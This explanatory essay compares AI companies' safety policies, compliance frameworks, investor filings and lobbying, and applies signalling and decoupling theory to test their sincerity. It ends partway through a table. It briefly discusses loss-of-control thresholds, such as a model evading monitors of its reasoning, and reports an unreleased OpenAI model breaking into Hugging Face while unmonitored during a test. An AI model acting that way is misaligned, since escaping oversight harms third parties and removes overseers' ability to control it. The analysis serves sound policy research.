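# How AI companies write safety policy for different audiences, and how to tell whether their public positions match their conduct

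## The documents, their audiences and five kinds of mismatch

Companies that build the most capable AI systems write a lot about the dangers of those systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish a policy on how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. They also write legally required documents, send proposals to legislators, warn investors, and set rules for customers and staff. These texts have different readers, authors and legal force, so a company can describe the same practice in several ways. Researchers, journalists and critics compare the texts with one another and with what the companies do. A mismatch between two documents, or between a document and conduct, is a divergence. Some divergences are evidence of dishonesty, but many arise because safety researchers, lawyers and lobbyists each write for their own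 readers.

### When Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, is the company's voluntary policy for managing severe risks from its models. It contains two promises to delay, both of which apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

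That leaves out the case most people would worry about, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. It reasons that pausing alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

The answer also depends on the date. Before February 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote already let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

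In October 2026, Anthropic gave investors another account when it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says there that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. In an earlier draft, which Wang and Soni (2026) described for Reuters in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Anthropic called continuous releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the final version to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own.

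On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had decided on its own to move the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to meet a higher standard of safety and security. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei also called for regulators with the power to block both releases and internal training where they judge the risk unacceptable. Yet Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress that, according to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, would set an enormously high bar for the government to block anything.

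Except perhaps for the draft bill's, these answers can all be true at once. A company can promise to delay in two situations, use its judgement in the rest, warn investors that its judgement may fail, and then delay in a case its promise didn't cover. But a reader of only the policy would expect a conditional rule, a reader of only the prospectus would expect steady releases, and neither would have predicted the six-week delay.

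### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That definition is too imprecise for legal use, so laws usually set a threshold based on the computing power used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, sets it at 10^26 operations.

*Catastrophic risk* has no single meaning. Anthropic uses it in its voluntary policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and states that it is not adopting any law's definition. OpenAI's definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, includes a risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. An accident that killed sixty people would count under OpenAI's definition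 but probably not under Anthropic's.

A *system card* is the document a company publishes when it launches a model. It describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what risks it found. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Williams and Freund note that these go further than system cards, because Anthropic has to assess the overall risk and explain why it went ahead.

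A *safety framework* is a company's standing plan for such risks. Anthropic's original framework was built from "if-then" commitments, under which the company must have stronger safeguards in place if a model passes a certain level of capability. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then based rules on the idea, so a safety framework can now be either a voluntary safety policy or a *compliance framework*, a document written to satisfy a particular law or code. Anthropic and OpenAI each have both.

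Two sets of promises to governments came before most of these laws. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to report publicly on capabilities and limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the commitments had no penalties or monitoring mechanism. The July 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful than any in the industry at the time, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the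 signing company's own best. The September wording therefore covers more models from companies behind the leaders.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The last commitment is blunter than anything about dangerous models in Anthropic's current policy, although the companies choose the thresholds themselves. Anthropic lists the Seoul commitments alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy in an account of its voluntary commitments.

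### Who gets which document

| Audience | Main documents | Usual drafters | Published? | If it is untrue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Voluntary safety policy, system cards | Safety and policy staff; executives and board approve the policy | Yes | No penalty specific to a voluntary policy; consumer-protection law may apply |
| Regulators | Compliance framework | Lawyers and compliance staff, with safety staff | Yes in California; in the EU the public may get only a summary | SB 53 forbids materially false statements, and the state can seek fines |
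| Lawmakers | Lobbying texts: letters, papers, draft bills | Policy and government-affairs staff | Sometimes | Usually embarrassment only; lying to a congressional investigation is a crime |
| Investors | Prospectus, including its risk factors | Company lawyers and finance staff, with the banks' lawyers | Yes, often after a confidential draft | Shareholders can sue and the securities regulator can act |
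| Customers and developers | Usage policy, behaviour specification | Lawyers and safety staff; researchers for the specification | Mostly | Contract and consumer law may cover false claims about the company's own practice |
| Staff | Fuller risk reports, internal reporting rules | Safety staff and lawyers | In part | Staff can complain internally or, with some legal protection, to the authorities |

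It matters who drafts a document, because a safety researcher worries about leaving out a danger, while a lawyer worries about including a statement the company might fail to live up to. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the voluntary policy, and the board approves them. At OpenAI, the legal team oversees updates to the compliance framework and decides which ones the company needs.

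Lobbying texts are the hardest documents for outsiders to follow. Some are public, like OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposes a national framework and a stronger federal safety institution. The public saw Anthropic's draft bill only because someone leaked it. A lobbying text can also change the legal consequences of another document for the company that wrote it. Anthropic asked lawmakers to make it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own framework, and SB 53 now contains such a ban. The law is otherwise mild. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one the governor had vetoed in 2024.

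Anthropic first submitted a draft of its prospectus confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator. The public version is 335 pages long, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of *risk factors*, the part that lists what could harm the business.

Unlike the other documents in the table, a usage policy consists mostly of promises made by customers, who accept it as a condition of using the model. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* describes the version of Anthropic's usage policy in force since 12 November 2026, which restricts election interference and weapons development, among other things, and bans sustained, needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude,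 describes how the company wants the model to behave.

Staff can see more than the public can. Anthropic commits to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones with all staff with regular clearance. Until July 2026, its policy required it to share the full text with all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

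### Why a company may write differently for different readers

There are good reasons for some of these differences. A public report that described exactly how a safeguard works would help people get around it, and Anthropic lists public safety among its grounds for redaction, along with legal duties, trade secrets and privacy. Statutes also use their own definitions. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while its compliance framework applies the relevant parts to legal requirements. Anthropic gave a similar explanation when it published its compliance framework in December 2025.

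Companies must disclose what might go wrong in the risk factors section of a filing, and they have good reason to be thorough, because a warning given in advance is a defence if shareholders later sue. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. So when Anthropic warns investors that its safeguards may fail, that does not mean it expects them to. The warning does show that the company has considered the possibility, so it cannot later claim otherwise.

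Enforcement has the same effect. A company will promise less in a document it can be fined for breaching than in one where it can set ambitious goals and miss some without penalty. This becomes a problem when the company shows the ambitious document to people who are protected only by the enforceable one.

### Five kinds of mismatch

The examples here are invented.

- *Different scope*: two documents cover different models, risks or activities. A company's public policy covers models that only its staff use, while its compliance framework covers only models on sale.
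- *Different strength*: two documents address the same thing with unequal firmness. The company tells the public it "will not" release a model that fails a test, and tells regulators it will "take the result into account".
- *Contradiction*: two statements made at the same time cannot both be sincere or both be true. The company publicly supports compulsory outside audits while its lobbyists ask a senator to strike them from a bill.
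- *Broken promise*: the company does not do what it said it would. It undertakes to publish a system card with every new model and launches one without.
- *Changed position*: a later statement replaces an earlier one. The company promises in 2024 to stop at a certain threshold, and in 2026 turns the promise into a goal.

A mismatch amounts to bad faith only if the company made a statement it did not believe, or a promise it did not intend to keep, and wanted someone to rely on it. Differences in scope and strength seldom show bad faith by themselves, because the reasons for writing differently for different audiences explain most of them. They become suspicious when the company hides the weaker text or quotes the stronger one to the wrong audience.

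A contradiction is much better evidence, though it may only mean that two departments hadn't read each other's work. Readers can learn a lot from how the company reacts once someone points it out. Broken promises range from trivial to grave. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. This broke the company's own rules, but it reported the failures itself and the delay was tiny.

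The tests for a changed position are whether the company announced the change and whether it had meant the original. Anthropic announced its February 2026 rewrite and gave reasons, which Williams and Freund largely accept. They also report the complaint that Anthropic had let people believe its old pause commitment was firmer than it was. Anthropic's openness in 2026 doesn't answer that complaint, which is about the earlier statement.

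Critics often mix these kinds of mismatch in a single list. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, goes through nine items that Calvin held against Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Calvin's list identifies no written promise that conflicts with the company's in-house chip team or its $500 billion in computing deals. The rewritten safety policy is a changed position. Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use of models concerns scope and strength. The draft bill, set against Amodei's public calls for regulators who can block a model, comes closest to a contradiction.

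Amodei answered with his own list of actions, including support for SB 53, unusually strict filtering of biology questions, the delayed release of a model called Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these actions came at substantial cost, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. The actions are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but they do not show whether its draft bill matched what Amodei says in public.

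## Why a company's statements and practice come apart

Suppose Anthropic's draft bill really is weaker than the regulation Amodei calls for in public. Someone may have decided to tell lawmakers one thing and the public another. The company may have taken a public position because outsiders expected one, and left its lobbying unchanged. Or whoever drafted the bill may never have compared it with Amodei's speeches. Outsiders can't observe the company's motives, but these explanations would produce different patterns of mismatch, some of which outsiders can see.

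### One speaker and two listeners

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models deliberate tailoring with a speaker who knows a fact that two listeners want to know. Economists call such talk "cheap" when a claim costs nothing to make, does not bind the speaker, and cannot be checked by the listeners. In one example, a firm's claims about its profits matter to both a bond-rating agency and a union. An AI company that addresses both lawmakers and investors is in much the same position.

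Suppose the company is either *cautious*, and will hold back a risky model, or *fast*, and will release it on schedule. Only the company knows which it is. Lawmakers would pass a lighter law for a cautious company than for a fast one, and investors would pay less for shares in the cautious company.

Here, the company's payoff from a listener is zero whenever that listener is wrong about whether the company is cautious or fast. When lawmakers believe the truth, the company gets v1 from them if it is cautious and v2 if it is fast. The corresponding payoffs from investors are w1 and w2. A negative payoff means the company would rather that listener were mistaken.

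In a closed meeting with lawmakers who believe what they hear, a cautious company gets v1 by telling the truth and 0 by lying, so it tells the truth if v1 is at least zero. A fast company does so if v2 is at least zero. Both conditions must hold, because if fast companies also call themselves cautious, lawmakers learn nothing from the word. Honesty with investors alone requires w1 and w2 to be at least zero. In public, lawmakers and investors hear the same claim, so a lie misleads both and brings 0. The truth brings v1 + w1 for a cautious company and v2 + w2 for a fast one, so public honesty requires both sums to be at least zero.

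So a company with reason to be honest with each audience in private also has reason to be honest in public, since two numbers that aren't negative can't add up to a negative one. The converse is false. Let v = (3, −2) and w = (−1, 3). In private, a fast company gains 2 by persuading lawmakers that it is cautious, and a cautious company gains 1 by persuading investors that it is fast, so neither audience can trust what it is told. But the public sums are 2 and 1, both positive, so neither company gains overall by lying in public. A fast company that called itself cautious would gain 2 from lawmakers and lose 3 from investors, and a cautious company that called itself fast would gain 1 from investors and lose 3 from lawmakers. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

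A second audience can also do harm. Let v = (1, 1) and w = (−3, 2). The company does better under whichever law fits how it really works, so it is honest with lawmakers in private. Investors still prefer a fast company, and a cautious one would lose 3 if they learned the truth. In public, the two payoffs add up to −2 for a cautious company and 3 for a fast one, so a cautious company would call itself fast, and nobody could rely on the announcement. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and suggest it is why treaty negotiations held entirely in public might produce only posturing.

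They distinguish five cases in all. The table gives a set of illustrative numbers for each.

| Case | v (lawmakers) | w (investors) | Honest with lawmakers alone? | Honest with investors alone? | Honest in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (4, 1) | (−3, 2) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | (3, −2) | (−1, 3) | No | No | Yes |
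| Subversion | (1, 1) | (−3, 2) | Yes | No | No |
| No communication | (1, −2) | (−3, 2) | No | No | No |

The numbers for one-sided discipline and subversion differ only in how much a cautious company gains when lawmakers know the truth. It gains 4 under one-sided discipline, which outweighs the 3 it loses with investors, but only 1 under subversion.

Incentives that make honesty possible don't guarantee it. If listeners expect empty talk, they ignore it, and the company then has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Gibbons argue that an honest company can break this stalemate if both listeners would act on the same guess about it without more information, because it can point out that it would have no motive to make its claim if the claim were false.

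The stalemate can last if the two audiences would guess differently from each other. With the earlier values, v = (3, −2) and w = (−1, 3), suppose that without information lawmakers would pass the light law and investors would pay the high price. A cautious company then gets 3 by staying vague and 2 by speaking plainly, and a fast company gets 3 and 1, so both prefer to stay vague. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that such a speaker might refuse to talk in public but still talk to each audience in private, without conveying any information.

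In laboratory experiments, people behave roughly as the theory predicts. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* found that speakers conveyed more information when a game's payoffs allowed honesty, and that adding an audience changed how they communicated.

The model leaves out reputation, so a company that lies faces no later consequences. It also assumes that nobody can verify a claim and that the speaker is a single mind, which no company is. It doesn't apply to a prospectus, which isn't cheap talk because shareholders can sue over it. Farrell and Gibbons also leave open what a listener should conclude when someone says privately what he could have said in public, which is the question a leaked bill raises. Some of their results don't hold in more complex cases. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) allowed three types of speaker and found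 situations in which the speaker can convey information in private even though nothing he says in public is credible.

Still, outsiders can use the model to look for tailored statements. These will depart from the truth in the direction each listener rewards, most of all where audiences can't compare what they were told. Critics who compare a company's documents make private statements public after the fact, so a company that expects the comparison has a reason to be consistent. As in the subversion case, however, a regulator who publishes every report may receive less candid ones.

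### Policies for show, and policies that miss their purpose

A company's statements and practice can also diverge with less calculation than that model assumes. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt departments, plans and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. These bring legitimacy and money, but they may also get in the way of the work, and different outsiders may want conflicting things. So the organisation keeps the official structure and lets daily work differ from it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

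Meyer and Rowan describe how an organization's statements and practice diverge. Managers delegate work to professionals and don't supervise it closely. They state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspection becomes a ceremony, and everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job. Meyer and Rowan say that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent", since people who share it often work hard behind the scenes to get good results.

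One consequence is that organisations in the same industry should have similar official structures but quite different practices. Eleven AI companies have safety frameworks of the same general kind, which fits the prediction about structures. Only evidence about what the companies do could confirm that their practices differ.

In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, Brunsson (1986) argues that an organisation facing conflicting outside demands can satisfy one group by what it says, another by what it decides and a third by what it does. He calls this hypocrisy. His best example is a Swedish town whose voters wanted several large building projects when it could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked a school first on a list of 44 projects and campaigned on it. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked it next to last. A month later they passed a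 budget that left it out and included four other projects. Many projects had received some kind of official support in less than a year, but of the four in the budget, the town built only a new town hall the following year.

Brunsson adds that talking in one direction can make it easier to act in the other. He suggests this may be why a liberal government, and not a socialist one, nationalized the most Swedish industry. If he is right, a company's strong words about safety might make it easier for the company to keep its safety practices weak. People usually treat such words as at least mild evidence of good practice, but on Brunsson's account they could be evidence of weak practice.

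A policy that matches practice can also mislead. Brunsson distinguishes decisions meant to start an action from decisions that describe an action already under way. A safety policy that only describes existing practice will match it, but it hasn't constrained anyone. To tell the difference, a reader needs to know whether practice changed after the policy appeared.

Carrying out a policy also doesn't guarantee that it works. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In *policy–practice decoupling*, the organisation doesn't carry out its policy. In *means–ends decoupling*, it does, but this does little for the policy's purpose. If an AI company promised to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon and then skipped the test, that would be policy–practice decoupling. Running the test as promised would be means–ends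 decoupling if the test couldn't reveal what the model could do. The evaluation failures that Anthropic admitted in 2024, a missed deadline and some weak tests, involved a little of both.

Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling is now the more common and more consequential form, because organisations face growing pressure to do what their policies say. They expect it where it is hard to see whether an activity serves its goal. They say it makes internal structures more complicated, keeps organisations constantly reforming and diverts resources from the main goal. By that standard, a large compliance department and frequent policy revisions are poor evidence of safety. But a company honestly trying to measure something difficult would look much the same.

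Other studies show that the existence of a plan can reveal little about what an organisation does. Bromley, Hwang and Powell interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities around San Francisco for *Decoupling revisited* (2012). Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first one, sometimes because a funder required it. The charities varied enormously in what they called a plan and how they used it. Promises to investors can also be symbolic. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American companies were under pressure to show that they controlled their managers, and many announced programmes to buy back their own shares. Westphal and Zajac found in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* that some bought the shares while others left the programmes largely symbolic.

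### Separate teams, deadlines and disagreements

Some gaps between what companies say and do are unintentional. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) tried to distinguish these from deliberate ones. They compared 17 multinationals in groups of two or three from the same industry. Each group had at least one company that carried out its social and environmental policies well and one that did so inconsistently. The researchers interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and trade unionists.

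The study found that managers responded deliberately when outsiders knew much less than they did about what went on inside the company, and their response depended on how they saw their own interests. When outsiders wanted conflicting things, gaps between statements and practice emerged without anyone planning them, depending on whether managers agreed about what outsiders wanted. One chemicals executive said "we can't manage everything from the center". AI companies seem to face both conditions, since outsiders see little of what happens inside them, and investors, campaigners and governments want different things. The study therefore gives no reason to presume either deceit or muddle at AI companies.

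Having lawyers, lobbyists and researchers each draft their own documents is enough to produce some mismatches. Brunsson notes that inconsistencies arise easily when departments are partly independent, even if everyone in them is consistent.

Deadlines make this worse. A lobbyist has to respond before a committee votes, and the finance team has to finish the prospectus before the share sale, whether or not the safety team has finished revising its policy. Anthropic's voluntary policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July, so a document based on the February text could have been out of date by then.

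A company's statements and practice may also differ because people inside it disagree. Researchers may want a promise to stop at some threshold, while executives may want to keep their options open, so they may publish a compromise that each side reads differently. When the company later acts on one reading, people who held the other will see a broken promise. Brunsson describes a similar process in budgeting, where some people argue for spending and others guard the money. They settle on a compromise, but the organisation then fails to carry out many of the decisions.

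If confusion within the company causes the mismatches, some of them should make the company look worse than it is. A risk report might omit a safeguard that the company has. Staff should also correct both flattering and unflattering errors once someone points them out. If nearly every error makes the company look better to that document's readers, and the errors remain after people complain, confusion is hard to believe as the cause. This test needs a fair sample of mismatches, including the unflattering errors that a critic's list of grievances won't contain. Executives are also responsible for the confusion if they know that their departments contradict one another and choose not to intervene.

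### Why costly actions are better evidence, and when they mislead

Any company can say it is cautious, so it makes sense to look for actions an insincere company wouldn't take. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 5 to a company. A cautious company loses only 3 by delaying a model, because it wanted some of the time for repairs anyway. A fast company loses 8 from the same delay, because it was counting on the early sales. The cautious company will delay and the fast one won't, so observers can tell them apart.

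A delay is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company would lose no more than the reward by delaying, while an insincere one would lose more than the reward. If neither would lose more than the reward, both would delay and observers would learn nothing. Even a large loss is therefore poor evidence unless a company that doesn't mean what it says would lose more.

Many impressive sacrifices don't clearly show that a company is sincere, because an insincere company might benefit from them too. Meyer and Rowan describe "ceremonial expenditures" such as hiring a Nobel Prize winner, which gets a university less teaching for its money but can bring research grants and brighter students. Hiring a famous safety researcher might bring an AI company similar benefits, whether or not it is sincere about safety. Farrell and Gibbons mention firms in the inflationary 1970s that were reluctant to change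 an accounting method that probably raised their tax bills. They may have kept it because it also made their profits look higher to the stock market.

A company may also sacrifice less than it appears to. If it is short of computing power or its product doesn't work yet, it can delay a model and describe the delay as caution. It can also support a law that would burden its rivals more than itself. To judge the sacrifice, outsiders have to estimate what the company would have done if it didn't care about safety, and they usually lack the figures to do so.

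The lack of a sacrifice is also ambiguous. A company that cared a great deal about safety would still keep releasing models if it accepted Anthropic's argument against pausing while rivals continue, and outsiders could have trouble distinguishing it from a company that didn't care. Even when a company does make a sacrifice, it is evidence mainly about the issue involved. A company might give up a contract over one use of its models and still lobby against outside audits.

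Letting outsiders inspect its operations is a more useful sign of a company's sincerity, because the risk is greatest for a company with something to hide. Crilly and colleagues point out that managers who see an advantage in complying may want outsiders to observe their operations directly or certify them, since people may not trust a company's own reports. But an insincere company would risk very little by allowing the ceremonial inspections that Meyer and Rowan describe. An audit distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones only if the auditor is free to choose what to examine and to report what it finds.

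## Voluntary safety policies and the separate documents written for regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document to meet legal requirements for a published safety framework, rather than submitting the safety policy it already had. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Both companies kept their voluntary policies, so each now has two documents describing how it handles severe risks.

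The voluntary policy promises more than the enforceable compliance framework on some points, including an important one about halting development, but the compliance framework is stricter on others. The texts therefore only partly support the obvious suspicion that companies put their ambitious promises in the document nobody can enforce and only the legal minimum in the other.

### From a law to a compliance framework

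OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage come from the definitions in SB 53, which also counts serious injuries. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law also requires large developers to publish their approach to certain subjects, including how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights and respond to safety incidents, but it mostly lets them decide what that approach is.

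The European Union is more prescriptive. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they meet those duties. Signatories must write a safety and security framework and assess at least four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

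Lawyers and safety staff then have to match what the company already does to each of these duties. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows what this involves. It is written for an imaginary company and marks which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53 and which from neither. It also shows that a framework can be written to satisfy both sets of rules without its writers thinking it is enough. METR says it does not believe the example is state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels, and that the example does not represent what it would recommend if there were no regulations.

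OpenAI did not mark where its text comes from, but many of the sources are easy to identify. Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This wording is unusual in a technical document and comes from SB 53. OpenAI reviews its reports on its most capable models every six months, with three exceptions that closely match those in METR's example because both follow the Code. It also cites international and American standards for managing AI risk, and SB 53 requires companies to explain how they use such standards.

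OpenAI used its voluntary policy where the law left the content open. The compliance framework sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the second tier closely follows the voluntary policy's High level, and the third copies the policy's Critical level almost word for word.

The last step is to publish the new document and explain why there are two. OpenAI and Anthropic both give the reason described earlier, that the voluntary policy can go beyond the law. Anthropic adds that its view of best practice may be one that "otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". Its voluntary policy covers less than the law does on some subjects, which this wording allows.

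### OpenAI's two frameworks

The voluntary document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April 2025.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in one incident |
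| Risk categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Models covered | Any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold not covered by existing safeguards, including major agents used only inside OpenAI | Models that meet the legal definitions and that OpenAI has released; internal use only in some cases, for the risk of evading oversight |
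| Who can change it | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | The legal team runs the process; a board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee material changes |
| Notice of changes | No set period | A change log with reasons, within 30 days of a material update |

The compliance framework defines harm much more strictly than the voluntary policy does. Even if "thousands" of deaths means only 2,000, the voluntary policy's figure is 40 times as high as the compliance framework's. If "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, its figure for damage is 200 times as high.

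However, the lower figure may change little in practice. OpenAI took its capability tiers from a policy designed around disasters that kill thousands, and it did not lower them to fit the new definition. A model that could help someone kill sixty people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the compliance framework without reaching the framework's second tier. The lower figure could still matter in the broader judgement OpenAI promises to make about any risk that remains after its safeguards. OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had.

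OpenAI's handling of harmful manipulation shows that a law can add a risk category to a company's safety documents without adding much else. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary policy, saying it did not fit the policy's criteria for severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle those risks through its terms of service, restrictions on political uses and monitoring for violations. Thirteen months later, OpenAI included the subject in its compliance framework as one of the Code's four risks. But it set no tiers for the risk, called its approach exploratory and said that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand. By contrast, METR's example has at least one tier beyond current capabilities for every selected risk.

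Nuclear and radiological weapons get similar treatment. They belong to the CBRN category, but the dangerous tiers in that category describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says that much of the relevant knowledge is classified and that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. These entries come close to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, since the official list covers more risks than the work behind it does, except that OpenAI admits the gap.

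Loss of control is a more substantial addition. The voluntary policy has a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, but it lists deception and sabotage of safeguards as "research categories", which have no thresholds. The compliance framework sets tiers for these abilities. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except for the parts about self-improvement.

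The compliance framework is weaker on models that OpenAI uses only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and gives a model that gets around oversight as an example. OpenAI's framework covers only that example. If an employee used an unreleased model to write a cyberweapon, the voluntary policy's security rules would be relevant, but the compliance framework's risk assessment might not apply.

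The difference matters in practice. During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Such an escape probably counts as getting around oversight, so the compliance framework may cover it. The framework also says that OpenAI runs models in isolated environments with outside connections restricted by default, but this description is so general that it gives readers little help in judging whether the isolation will hold.

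#### What happens when a model becomes "Critical"

The most important difference is what OpenAI commits to do when a model reaches the highest level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. Under the voluntary policy, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The enforceable compliance framework puts the same ability in its third tier but doesn't require OpenAI to halt development. In that framework, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and says that a model within those levels "may be approved for continued development".

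OpenAI soon had to apply the voluntary version. In August 2026, it concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which added roughly 20% to their computing needs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company stops a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold.

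This is decent evidence that an unenforceable policy can affect what a company does, but it isn't conclusive, because the Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI reasons to slow down apart from the policy. It is also hard to tell whether the pauses amounted to the promised halt, because that depends on when OpenAI had "specified" its Critical safeguards, and the policy doesn't require it to publish the specification or announce the date.

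The episode also showed how quickly the two documents can diverge. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the voluntary policy before any model became Critical. It announced a rewrite only two weeks before it confirmed Astra's status. Much of the policy dated from December 2023, and OpenAI said it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Yet the compliance framework, then less than three months old, had taken its highest tiers from that policy. If the rewrite changes the thresholds, OpenAI's lawyers will have to decide whether to change the compliance framework too. The 30-day deadline for publishing an updated framework starts only once OpenAI has made the update.

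Unlike the compliance framework, the voluntary policy explicitly allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival. This difference between the documents may matter less than it seems, since OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable and could take rivals into account when it does.

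### Anthropic's two frameworks

| | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary, July 2026) | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
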